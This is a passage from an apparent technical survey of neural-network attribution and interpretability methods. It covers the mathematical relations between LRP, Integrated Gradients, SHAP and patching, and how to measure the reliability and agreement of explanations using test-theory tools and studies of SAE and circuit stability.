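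The proof requires ReLU throughout the network, although it also allows max-pooling, which passes on only the largest of several values. The software must apply the same rule at every layer and start from the score before any final squashing function. The small number ε, which prevents division by zero, must be negligible. With other nonlinearities, the equality can fail badly. A sigmoid neuron outputs 0.5 when its input is 0, so the ratio of output to input becomes enormous near zero, while the slope never exceeds 1/4. Ancona and colleagues found that in this case ε-LRP concentrated its scores on a few features and gave no meaningful result.

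### What a bias changes

The network above has no biases. Changing its second neuron to ReLU(a − b − 0.25) adds a bias of −0.25 and raises the output to 2.25. The table gives the scores for a and b before and after the change, using zero wherever a method needs a reference or filler value.

| Method | Without the bias | With the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| ε-LRP, bias counted in zⱼ | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
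| ε-LRP, bias left out of zⱼ | (1, 1) | (1.5, 0.75) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1, 1) | (1.5, 0.75) |
| Shapley values | (1.25, 0.75) | (1.5, 0.75) |
| Occlusion | (1.5, 1) | (1.75, 1) |

Gradient times input stays the same because the bias doesn't alter the slopes at this point. ε-LRP gives the same result if the software includes the bias in zⱼ. The bias then receives the remaining 0.25 of the output. Integrated Gradients changes because the second neuron is now inactive for the first half of the line from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5). The slopes are (2, 1) on that half and (1, 2) on the other, so they average (1.5, 1.5), and multiplying by the inputs gives (1.5, 0.75).

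The literature is inconsistent about this condition. Sarpong and Commey say that the equality between ε-LRP and gradient times input fails when a network has biases, and cite Ancona and colleagues. But Ancona and colleagues allow biases in their proof of that equality. They exclude biases from a different proof, which equates ε-LRP with DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. The table shows that, for a network with biases, the equality with gradient times input depends on whether the software includes the bias in zⱼ. Two programs labeled ε-LRP can therefore return different scores for the same network.

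A numerical match does not prove that two methods are the same. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree exactly in the right-hand column but differ in the left-hand column. A researcher who tested only the network and input in the right-hand column might therefore mistake them for the same method.

### Networks in which Integrated Gradients needs one gradient

Without biases, doubling both inputs doubles the small network's output. The slopes are then the same all along the line from zero to the input, so their average equals the slope at the input. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) proves a general version. If multiplying all inputs by a positive number α multiplies the output by αᵏ, for some k of at least 1, Integrated Gradients from zero equals gradient times input divided by k. The network that multiplied income by repayment record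 has k = 2. For the applicant with a value of 1 on each, gradient times input gives each feature 1, and Integrated Gradients gives each 1/2.

Because of this result, Integrated Gradients needs only one gradient calculation for these networks, instead of the usual 20 to 300 or so. Hesse and colleagues call the method X-Gradient and acknowledge that its formula is the same as gradient times input. They use the new name only for bias-free networks, where the formula has properties that it generally lacks elsewhere. One of these is completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the reference. The name therefore indicates the kind of network, but a reader who saw only the two names would probably assume that they referred to different calculations.

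Axioms offer another way to prove that two methods are the same. If only one method satisfies a list of axioms, any two procedures that satisfy the list are the same method. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, claimed this kind of uniqueness for it, but other researchers later found counterexamples. Lundstrom's *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives four replacements. One of them combines completeness with three other axioms. Linearity requires the scores for a weighted sum of two networks to be the same weighted sum of their scores, the dummy axiom requires a score of zero for an unused input, and symmetric monotonicity relates the order of scores to the order of slopes. Each of Lundstrom's results holds within a stated class of attribution methods, so a method outside that class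 could satisfy the same axioms and still differ from Integrated Gradients.

### Several rules called LRP

The same kind of algebra can reveal a jingle case. Another version of LRP, LRP-α1β0, passes relevance back only along positive contributions. In the small network without the bias, the second neuron contributes negatively, so it receives no relevance. The rule assigns the whole output of 2 to the first neuron, then divides it between a and b in proportion to their contributions of 2 and 0.5. The resulting scores are (1.6, 0.4) instead of (1, 1). With the bias, the scores are (1.8, 0.45). Their ratio is still four to one, so changing the second neuron affected only their overall size.

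In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) show that something similar happens in deep networks. Under this rule, passing relevance back through a layer multiplies it by a matrix without negative entries. They prove that under mild conditions a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix that turns every vector into a multiple of one fixed vector. Software usually rescales a heatmap before displaying it, so the last layers, which determine the predicted class, have little influence on the picture. For one photo they gave to VGG-16, an image classifier, the heatmap for "Persian cat" was almost the same as the one for "King Charles spaniel".

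The theorem describes a limit, but a real network has a finite number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues also measured how quickly the later layers lose influence, using 200 images and two large classifiers. This loss was strong for LRP-α1β0 and still present for the commonly used setting α = 2, β = 1. Excitation backpropagation also uses the α1β0 rule, as does deep Taylor decomposition for layers that follow a ReLU, so three differently named methods can share one rule. The name "LRP" alone is also ambiguous, since it may refer to gradient times input or to a quantity that barely depends on the class being explained.

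### Methods that redraw the input

Deconvnet and guided backpropagation produce much sharper pictures than an ordinary saliency map. They differ from it only in how they send a signal back through each ReLU. The saliency map lets the signal through wherever the neuron was active. Deconvnet lets through only positive signals, whether or not the neuron was active. Guided backpropagation applies both restrictions.

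In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analysed guided backpropagation in a convolutional network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so an explanation of it should look like noise. They proved that guided backpropagation instead returns approximately the input image, whichever output it is supposed to explain.

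A random filter tends to respond to an image patch when its weights point in roughly the same direction as the patch. Adding up the weights of all the filters that responded cancels their random differences and leaves the patch. Guided backpropagation does this because it discards negative signals, so every filter has a positive multiplier. An ordinary saliency map multiplies about half the filters by negative numbers, so the patch cancels too and only noise remains. Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of a thousand filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, are enough to recover the image with an error below 0.1.

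Deconvnet produces noise in the simplest version of this network. Adding max-pooling makes it recover the input image, as guided backpropagation does, but imperfectly, which may explain the odd textures in its pictures. The proof doesn't directly cover trained weights, but in a trained VGG-16, each method's picture barely changed across the classes that Nie and colleagues tried, while the saliency map changed greatly. Both methods come closer to measuring what is in the photograph than why the network chose a class.

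### Four unifying schemes

Several research groups have gone beyond comparing pairs of methods and looked for a single formula that covers many of them. Each formula leaves some choices open, and each method corresponds to a different set of choices.

| Scheme | Common form | Choices left open |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor interactions | Divide the output into effects of single inputs and of groups, then share them out | The reference input and the share each input receives |
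| Functional ANOVA with game theory | The same, with effects defined by averaging over absent inputs | How to fill in absent inputs, how much of each group effect to count, which behaviour to explain |
| Removal-based explanation | Remove inputs and record what changes | How to remove inputs, which behaviour to explain, how to summarize the changes |
| Local function approximation | Fit a simple function to the network near an input | The neighbourhood, the measure of error, the type of simple function |

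*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the Taylor scheme with a classifier that recognizes a study room from the formula 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each variable is 1 if the object is in the picture. With all three present, the output is 5. The book has an effect of 3 by itself, and the three objects together have an effect of 2. Shapley values assign the book all of the first effect and a third of the second, for a score of 3⅔. Occlusion assigns it all of both, for a score of 5, but also assigns the desk and the lamp 2 each, so its scores add up to 9 rather than the output of 5.

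Integrated Gradients divides a group effect among the inputs in proportion to their powers in the formula. If a loan score contained the term income² × repayment record, Integrated Gradients would assign two thirds of that term to income and one third to repayment record, while Shapley values would assign half to each. When every power is 1, as in the study-room formula, the two methods agree.

The scheme has gaps. Deng and colleagues list gradient times input as the method that keeps only first-order terms of a Taylor series around the reference, but it uses slopes at the input rather than at the reference, as that series would. For the product of income and repayment record, all first-order terms around zero are zero, but gradient times input assigns 1 to each feature. The classification made more sense in an earlier version, *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution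 Methods* (2021), where the series is taken around the input. Most of the results for LRP and DeepLIFT describe only one layer at a time, with ε-LRP the main exception. The experiments tested seven of the fourteen methods and excluded ReLU networks because a Taylor series requires a smooth function.

In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) make explicit the choice of whether an absent input takes a fixed reference value or a value drawn from its marginal or conditional distribution. The other choice is how much of the group effects to count. In the product network, with absent features set to zero, income has a pure effect of 0 when it acts alone, a full effect of 1 when repayment record is already present, and a Shapley value of 1/2.

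This scheme also shows when a choice makes no difference. Marginal and conditional draws give the same effects when the inputs are independent, just as they give the same SHAP values. If, in addition, the network's formula contains only products of different inputs, with no squares or higher powers, a fixed reference at the average input also gives the same effects. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that their effects with a fixed reference equal the Taylor effects of Deng and colleagues, provided that the Taylor series represents the network. Game theorists had long used the same quantity for groups under the name Harsanyi dividend, so the schemes for detecting jangle themselves contain a case of it.

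*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) bases its scheme on how methods remove parts of the input. The scheme fits occlusion, LIME and SHAP well but does not naturally cover the raw gradient, which removes nothing. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) includes gradients by treating an explanation as a simple function fitted to the network. The raw gradient is then the best linear fit in a vanishingly small neighbourhood of the input, and LIME is a fit over a larger one.

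### Patching and its first-order estimate

Methods for internal components are mathematically related in similar ways. Activation patching needs a separate run for every component it tests, which takes a lot of compute in a large model. Attribution patching instead multiplies the change in a component's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. One backward pass computes the gradients for all components. If the change is the difference between two runs, the formula is gradient times input again, with an activation in place of the input and the other run as the reference.

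Activation patching and attribution patching agree exactly when the output is a straight-line function of the activation over the range of the patch. Suppose instead that the output is ReLU(z), where z is −1 in the refused applicant's run and 2 in the accepted applicant's run. Patching 2 into the refused applicant's run raises the output from 0 to 2, but attribution patching estimates an effect of 0 because the slope at −1 is zero. Patching −1 into the accepted applicant's run lowers the output by 2, but attribution patching predicts a fall of 3 because the slope at 2 is one.

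Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, writes these methods and several others as one equation, y = Ax + w. Each row of A records which components an experimenter changed and by how much, y contains the measured responses, x contains the unknown effects, and w is whatever the linear prediction misses. An experiment that changes two components at once yields only a weighted sum of their effects, so separating them requires further experiments with different weights.

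The equation does not make the methods equivalent, and Erramilli states a separate target for each. For patching one component at a time, x contains the effects of changes of a certain size, while for attribution patching it contains the effects of infinitesimal changes. In a small transformer trained on artificial data, the gradient predicted 94% of the variation in the responses to new interventions at one size, but only 82% at a size 1.6 times as large. Multiplying its predictions by a single correction factor, estimated from a few real interventions, raised the 82% to 96%.

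No such factor can correct for a missing interaction. If the output is the product of two activations that are both zero, changing either one alone has no effect and both slopes are zero, but changing both together changes the output. Erramilli found that adding a term for pairs improved predictions for GPT-2 small on a task of completing sentences with a name. For refusals by Qwen-2.5-7B, a corrected sum of single effects explained 98% of the variation, and adding pairs made no detectable improvement.

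The common equation can also show that different experiments estimate the same quantities. In the small transformer, Erramilli patched 32 components one by one, then estimated their effects from 12 experiments that each changed several components. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.989. This worked because four components accounted for almost all of the sum of squared effects, and changing several components together had roughly the sum of their separate effects.

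### What no method can do

Some proofs show that no attribution method can have every property a user might want. Ancona and colleagues start from the natural requirement that the scores of any group of inputs add up to the drop in output from removing that group. No scores can meet this requirement for the product network when income and repayment record are both 1. Removing either input lowers the output by 1, so each needs a score of 1. But removing both also lowers the output by only 1, so the two scores should add up to 1. The conflict arises because one number per input is too little to describe how inputs work together. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they studied, including Integrated Gradients and occlusion, meet the requirement for groups of every size only when the network behaves linearly.

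Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider what a user can infer from a score. If a network's only input x is income, the reference is 0 and an applicant has x = 1, completeness requires the score to be f(1) − f(0). The functions f(x) = x and f(x) = 3x − 2x² both equal 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, so every complete method gives x a score of 1 in both. But a small increase in x from 1 raises the output of the first function and lowers that of the second, whose slope at 1 is −1. A refused applicant therefore cannot tell from the score whether more income would help.

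The theorems extend this to many inputs for methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. If the class of possible networks is flexible enough, these methods can do no better than random guessing on some questions about how a network behaves near an input. Sarpong and Commey summarize the result as a conflict among reasonable requirements that makes disagreement between methods unavoidable. Their summary is looser than what Bilodeau and colleagues prove, which concerns what can be inferred from the scores. The theorems also do not rule out methods aimed at the specific question. The raw gradient, which is not complete, distinguishes the two functions, as does running the network again with a slightly higher income.

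The no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues concerns the neighbourhood in which an explanation has to be accurate. Suppose the loan score is the square of income and an applicant has an income of 1. The best straight line very close to that point is 2x − 1. It predicts 1.2 at an income of 1.1, where the true score is 1.21, but −1 at an income of 0, where the true score is 0. The line x, which joins the applicant to a reference at 0, is exact at 0 but predicts only 1.1 at an income of 1.1. No straight line is best both near the applicant and at the reference. More generally, the theorem shows that when the simple function cannot match the network everywhere, an explanation fitted to one neighbourhood can do badly in another.

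Despite these results, a particular question may have a correct answer. In the last example, the user can choose a line once they decide whether to explain a small raise or the distance from zero.

### A shared template is not a shared construct

Methods that fit the same unifying scheme don't necessarily measure the same thing, because fitting a template can be trivial. In the Taylor scheme, a score is a weighted sum of effects, and if an input has any effect by itself, some weight on that effect will reproduce any score. The informative part of the proofs is the rule that fixes each method's weights in advance for every network. Shapley values and occlusion fit the same template, but their rules gave the book different scores, 3⅔ and 5.

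Even the same rule can estimate different quantities under different settings. The two kinds of SHAP value for f(x1, x2) = x1 both use Shapley's formula, but only one of them gives the unused input a score of zero. An auditor can treat two reports as one piece of evidence only if the rule, the settings and the conditions of the proof all match.

When two methods are mathematically the same, what researchers know about one also applies to the other. For example, gradient times input, like the plain gradient, misses an input whose effect has levelled off. In a ReLU network, ε-LRP misses such inputs too, although it is not described in terms of gradients.

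Methods with different formulas may still be useful measures of the same construct. DeepLIFT's standard rule replaces each neuron's slope with its average slope between the reference and the input. In a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, this gives exactly the same scores as Integrated Gradients. With more layers it only approximates those scores, and how closely has to be measured for each network. If the network multiplies activations together, DeepLIFT's scores may not even add up to the change in output.

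## Measuring how much of a method's output is noise

Suppose a researcher scores the influence of income on 500 loan decisions, once with LIME and once with Shapley values estimated by sampling, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.45. The methods may measure different things, or they may measure the same thing with so much random variation that their scores cannot correlate more strongly. To tell which, the researcher first has to run each method again on the same decisions and check how closely its new scores match its old ones.

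### True score and error

Classical test theory, the standard account of noise in mental tests, writes an observed score as X = T + E, a true score plus an error. The true score is the average the method would give over endless repetitions. It need not be correct, since a method with a systematic fault has a faulty true score. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the two variances add up, and

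reliability = variance of T / (variance of T + variance of E)

If LIME's true scores for income have a variance of 6 across applicants and its errors have a variance of 4, its reliability is 0.6. Reliability depends on the applicants as well as on LIME. Among applicants with similar finances, the variance of the true scores might be only 1, and the same errors would then give a reliability of 0.2.

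Nobody can observe T, but a researcher can run LIME twice on the same applicants, with fresh altered copies each time, and correlate the results. The two runs have the same true scores but different errors, so this test-retest correlation estimates the reliability. For a split-half estimate, which needs only one run, the researcher divides the altered copies into two random halves, fits LIME's weighted sum to each and correlates the two sets of scores.

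Each half contains fewer copies than the full run, so its scores are noisier. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. If a measurement has reliability ρ, one that is k times as long has reliability

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If the halves correlate at 0.6, the full run has a reliability of 2 × 0.6 / (1 + 0.6) = 0.75. Tripling the number of copies would raise this to 3 × 0.75 / (1 + 2 × 0.75) = 0.9. The formula assumes that the extra copies are as informative as the first ones and that their errors are independent.

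### Correcting a correlation for noise

Errors that are unrelated to each other add variance to both sets of scores without adding anything to their covariance, so they pull the correlation towards zero. Charles Spearman's correction for attenuation reverses this:

corrected correlation = r / √(rel₁ × rel₂)

Suppose LIME has a reliability of 0.6 and the Shapley estimator 0.5. Correcting the observed correlation of 0.45 for noise gives 0.45 / √(0.6 × 0.5) = 0.82. With this much noise, two methods that measured exactly the same construct would correlate at only about 0.55, so 0.45 is evidence that both methods measure one construct badly. If both reliabilities were 0.95, the corrected correlation would be only 0.47. Noise could not explain the disagreement, and the methods would probably be measuring two constructs.

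A corrected correlation of 0.82 doesn't make the methods interchangeable. It applies to scores averaged over many runs, whereas an auditor who runs each method once gets scores that correlate at 0.45.

Spearman's correction can mislead when the two methods' errors are correlated. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that error can inflate a correlation as well as reduce it, and that the correction holds only for simple additive errors that are uncorrelated. Suppose two methods fill in absent inputs from the same random sample of applicants, and an unusual sample shifts both scores for an applicant by the same amount. If the methods' true scores are uncorrelated, but this shared error makes up 40% of the variance in each score, the observed correlation is 0.4. Dividing by the reliability of 0.6 raises it to 0.67, even further from the true correlation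 of zero.

A poor estimate of reliability can also distort the corrected correlation. If both reliabilities are estimated at 0.3, the correction turns an observed correlation of 0.45 into 1.5, which is above the maximum possible value of 1. Reliability estimates can be very uncertain, especially when they come from few models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of safety tests for language models, estimated a reliability of 0.251 from five models, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

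### Dividing the error among its sources

A test-retest figure includes only the error that changes between the two runs. The gradient of a fixed network at a fixed input is the same every time, so rerunning it suggests perfect reliability, but it may change a lot if the bank retrains the network. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, replaces the single error term with one term for each source of variation, or facet.

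*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formula for people who answer several test items marked by several raters. In the bank's case, applicants (p) take the place of people, the samples that SHAP uses to fill in absent inputs (b) replace items, and networks trained from different random seeds (s) replace raters. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices. The reliability of a score averaged over n_b samples and n_s networks is

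σ²_p / (σ²_p + σ²_pb/n_b + σ²_ps/n_s + σ²_pbs/(n_b n_s))

σ²_p is the variance between applicants that stays the same across samples and seeds. The next two terms measure how much the differences between applicants change with the sample and with the seed, and the last contains everything else. Suppose these four variances are 6, 1, 2 and 1.

| Design | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 sample, 1 network | 6 / (6 + 1 + 2 + 1) | 0.60 |
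| 10 samples, 1 network | 6 / (6 + 0.1 + 2 + 0.1) | 0.73 |
| 1 sample, 10 networks | 6 / (6 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.1) | 0.82 |

With one network, no number of samples can raise the reliability above 6/8 = 0.75.

These figures suit a claim about how the bank's training procedure tends to use income, but an auditor usually asks about the one network that made the decision. Differences due to the seed are then part of what the auditor wants to know, so their variance counts as true-score variance. This gives a single SHAP run a reliability of (6 + 2)/10 = 0.8. Correcting a correlation between two methods applied to this network therefore requires 0.8 rather than 0.6.

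The choice of inputs becomes a facet when the claim is about a network component in general. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a person's score on a test of human performance depends heavily on which tasks they get, so a dependable score takes many tasks. For the same reason, measuring a component whose effect varies from prompt to prompt takes many prompts.

Hyperparameters, the settings a user chooses, need more care because some of them change the quantity being estimated. In occlusion, for example, scores computed with different filler values measure different quantities, and averaging over the fillers as if they were a source of error would hide this.

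Researchers estimate the variances by crossing the facets, for example by running every sample with every network. The estimates are sometimes negative. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero but takes them to mean that the design could not separate the facet from noise, so the facet may still have an effect.

### Rerunning SHAP

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured two of these sources separately. They held a trained model fixed and ran SHAP with five different samples of 100 people, which it used to fill in absent inputs. They also kept SHAP's settings fixed and retrained the model from different seeds. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on two small datasets (392 and 988 people), while the choice of sample caused more on two datasets of about 45,000 people. The effect of retraining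 is not perfectly isolated, because the software did not let them fix SHAP's random choice of feature subsets.

The results also depended on whether the comparison used scores or rankings. The numerical distance between two runs almost never exceeded the threshold set from random scores, but the rankings were much less stable. For one type of neural network trained on the larger of two credit datasets, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs on the same person and the same network. On the two small datasets, the leading feature ranked first in 96 to 97% of runs. When several features have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can reorder them. If the bank's refusal letters list the top reasons, the bank needs to measure the reliability of the ranking, because reliable scores do not guarantee a reliable ranking.

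Filling in absent inputs from a few cluster centres that summarize the training data made the reruns far more consistent. On the larger credit dataset, it also produced scores roughly three to eight times further from those based on the full training data than random samples did. Hwang and colleagues point out that the summary defines a different target, so the more consistent scores are not better estimates of the original one.

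### An index called reliability

In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose a single index for the stability of explanations. They make a small change, such as adding noise to the input, duplicating a feature, moving to the next time step or using a later version of the network from the same training run. They then measure the drift Δ, which is the average distance between the explanations before and after the change, and calculate the index as 1/(1 + Δ). They applied it to models of brain recordings, activity sensors, Norwegian electricity demand and photographs. For brain recordings, Integrated Gradients had a drift of 0.9968 under input noise (an index of 0.50) but only 0.0236 between time steps (an index of 0.98).

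This index is not a reliability in the test-theory sense, because it doesn't include true-score variance. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that a method returning the same explanation for everything scores a perfect 1. In test theory, the reliability of such a method is undefined because its scores have no variance. Their random baseline drifted by 0.0042 between time steps on the brain recordings, so random scores look more reliable than Integrated Gradients on that measure.

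Some of the drift may also be correct behaviour, since a later version of a network can use its inputs differently. The reported numbers also warrant caution, because one drift for SHAP is −0.2885, which is impossible for an average distance, and a method called MCIR has zero drift by construction. The index can still help users who want explanations that change little under a stated disturbance, but using it in the correction for attenuation would be a jingle error.

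### Equally accurate models that use different inputs

A method's scores may vary because the models vary. Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, fitted 10,000 logistic regression models, which classify using a weighted sum of their inputs, to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. For each of 100 ways of splitting the patients into training and test sets, Bensmail fitted 100 models that differed only in the strength of regularization, a penalty on large weights. Mean accuracy was 98.38%, and strongly and weakly penalized models differed by only 0.21 percentage points.

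Their explanations differed far more. LIME ranked the gene HMGCS2 among the 50 most important in 73 of the 100 splits for strongly penalized models and in none for weakly penalized models. For the gene CCK, the counts were 2 and 87. LIME adds some sampling noise, but SHAP always gives the same scores for a given model of this type. The genes that SHAP ranked as important also changed gradually with the penalty, and this change came from differences between the models.

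Averaging removed real information here, although it is a good remedy for noise. Bensmail simulated researchers who average explanations over a range of penalties and report the top 50 genes. The gene HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 reports from a conventional range. The model that the reported list most resembled depended on where the researcher centred the range (rank correlation 0.92 across 350 simulated researchers).

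When researchers resample the patients instead, both the models and the people being explained change. Bensmail separated the two by comparing the overlap of top-50 lists in three conditions, with the same number of patients in each:

- one model explained on two separate groups of patients
- two models explained on the same group
- two models explained on separate groups

The first condition shows how much disagreement the choice of patients produces by itself, and the second removes that source of disagreement. Bensmail applied this to a published procedure for finding disease markers, refitted on 20 resamples of its data. The models still disagreed when explained on the same patients. Even the closest refit contained only 23 of the 50 genes on the averaged list, and none of the 50 appeared in all 20 refits.

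### Dictionaries that change with the seed

Researchers can retrain a sparse autoencoder (SAE) while keeping the network it describes fixed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared the weights that detect it or the weights that write it back, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. A cosine of 1 means two directions coincide, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

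Dictionaries for the small language model Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 items each, shared only 42% of their items. Those for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 items each, shared 30%. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the items in one dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Many unshared items had accurate verbal descriptions, so a clear description of an item is weak evidence that another SAE would find it.

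A larger study suggests that much of this instability is not pure noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, an item reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, and most items reappeared either almost always or almost never. This figure may be higher than the earlier one because the team used a different model, smaller dictionaries of about 16,000 items, and a test that compared only decoder weights. Removing unstable items damaged the reconstruction of the activations much less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many unstable items to compensate for their being active less often.

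The unstable items also covered much the same region of activation space in each SAE. Suppose one SAE learns three perpendicular directions, and another learns a direction exactly midway between them. That direction lies in the same three-dimensional space, but its cosine with each of the first three is 0.58, so it fails the 0.7 test. The SAEs may cover the same space but divide it into different directions. A claim about the space can therefore be reliable even when a claim about a single item is not. If the bank's researcher claims that the network has its own unit for "falling balances", the item should reappear when they retrain the SAE, but it need not if they claim only that deleting this item from this SAE raises certain scores.

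### Circuits that change with the prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced the variation in circuits to several stages of the calculation. They first computed the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was about half the mean, and this variation is real because the effects were not estimated. With attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, which shows that the approximation adds error.

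Next, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new sets of prompts from the original set, with replacement, and searched for a circuit using each. The average Jaccard index between two of these circuits, across three models and three tasks, was 0.561, so on average 56.1% of the connections found in either circuit were in both. At that average, two circuits of 100 connections would share about 72. They tentatively suggest 0.8, or about 89 shared connections, as the minimum for a stable circuit.

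The index may make the underlying scores look noisier than they are. If a connection's effect has a standard deviation of half its mean, averaging over 100 prompts reduces the standard error to 5% of the mean. But a circuit includes only connections above a cut-off, and small errors can swap those just above it with those just below. The index counts every connection equally, so the strongest ones could be stable while the rest change, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge.

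Changing the settings had larger effects. In one test on a Llama model, the overlap was only 0.086 after two changes: taking the median effect over prompts instead of the sum, and patching in activations from a contrasting prompt instead of average activations. Both changes alter the quantity being estimated, so this figure does not measure noise alone.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) shows that only some of the variation can be removed. The usual shortcut averages a connection's slopes along a path between two inputs, with equal weight for each slope. The paper's method weights each slope by how far the activation moves on that part of the path. Across samples of 1,000 prompts, its circuits overlapped at least as much as those from the usual method, so part of the earlier instability came from the estimator.

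When GPT-2 small chose between singular and plural verbs, rewording the prompts changed the circuits found. They fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates. Méloux and colleagues had found an overlap of 0.799 after paraphrasing, but they did not paraphrase the prompts for this task. Using more prompts would make an average over both groups of templates more precise, but the resulting circuit might not be one the model uses for either group.

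## Testing whether methods with the same target agree

Once researchers know how noisy two methods are, they can test for convergent validity, which requires methods with the same declared estimand. Suppose the bank wants to know how much each input contributes to an applicant's loan score, compared with the average applicant. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values can all measure this, because each can use the average applicant as its reference input. The plain gradient measures a slope instead, so it doesn't belong in this test.

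The researcher then uses these methods to explain the same output of the same network for the same applicants. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), a study of 24 datasets, found that models with identical predictions can receive very different attributions, especially if one is tree-based and the other linear. If a researcher ran one method on a tree model and another on a neural network, any disagreement could come from the models rather than the methods, even if the models made the same predictions.

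### Choosing a measure of agreement

Researchers also have to decide what counts as agreement. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists from American technology and finance companies about this. All but one thought that the raw scores of different methods were not comparable. Most cared whether methods agreed on the top features (21 people), their signs (19), their order (18), and the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score (16). Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures of agreement.

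The measures can conflict. Suppose method A ranks six features 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 by the size of their scores, ignoring signs. Method B ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, 6 and gives feature 2 the opposite sign from A. For measures that require a cut-off, the table compares the top three features.

| Measure | What it reports | Value here | Average for random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top three that both methods include | 3/3 | 0.50 |
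| Rank agreement | Share that both include at the same rank | 1/3 | 0.17 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both include with the same sign | 2/3 | 0.25 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that both include at the same rank and with the same sign | 1/3 | 0.08 |
| Rank correlation | Correlation between the two rankings of all six features | 0.94 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of the 15 pairs of features that both put in the same order | 14/15 | 0.50 |

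The rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. Two features each move by one place, so the correlation is 1 − 12/210 = 0.94. It is high despite a serious conflict over feature 2. If that feature is the repayment record, it helped the applicant according to one method and hurt the applicant according to the other. A bank that lists reasons in its refusal letters therefore needs sign agreement, and it should choose the measure before seeing the results.

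Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* that correlating two methods' scores can give a different result from correlating their ranks. For example, the scores (10, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01) and (10, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03) have an ordinary correlation of almost exactly 1, because the first feature dominates both, but a rank correlation of only 0.2. If the small scores are negligible, the ordinary correlation is the better measure of agreement.

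### The disagreement problem

In the same interviews, 22 of the 25 data scientists said they almost always used several methods to explain a prediction, and 21 said they had often found that the methods disagreed. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem and measured it among six methods: LIME, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and KernelSHAP. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted sum to copies with some features masked.

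| Data | Models | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: 7 features of 4,937 criminal defendants | Logistic regression, neural network, random forest, boosted trees | For the neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants |
| German Credit: 20 features of 1,000 loan applicants | The same four types | Rank agreement was lower than for COMPAS with logistic regression and the neural network |
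| AG News: sentences from news articles | A neural text classifier | Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs; rank correlations with other methods were 0.4 to 0.6 for LIME and 0.2 to 0.4 for KernelSHAP |
| 1,449 photographs | ResNet-18, an image classifier | LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on image regions; Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had one of 0.001 on pixels |

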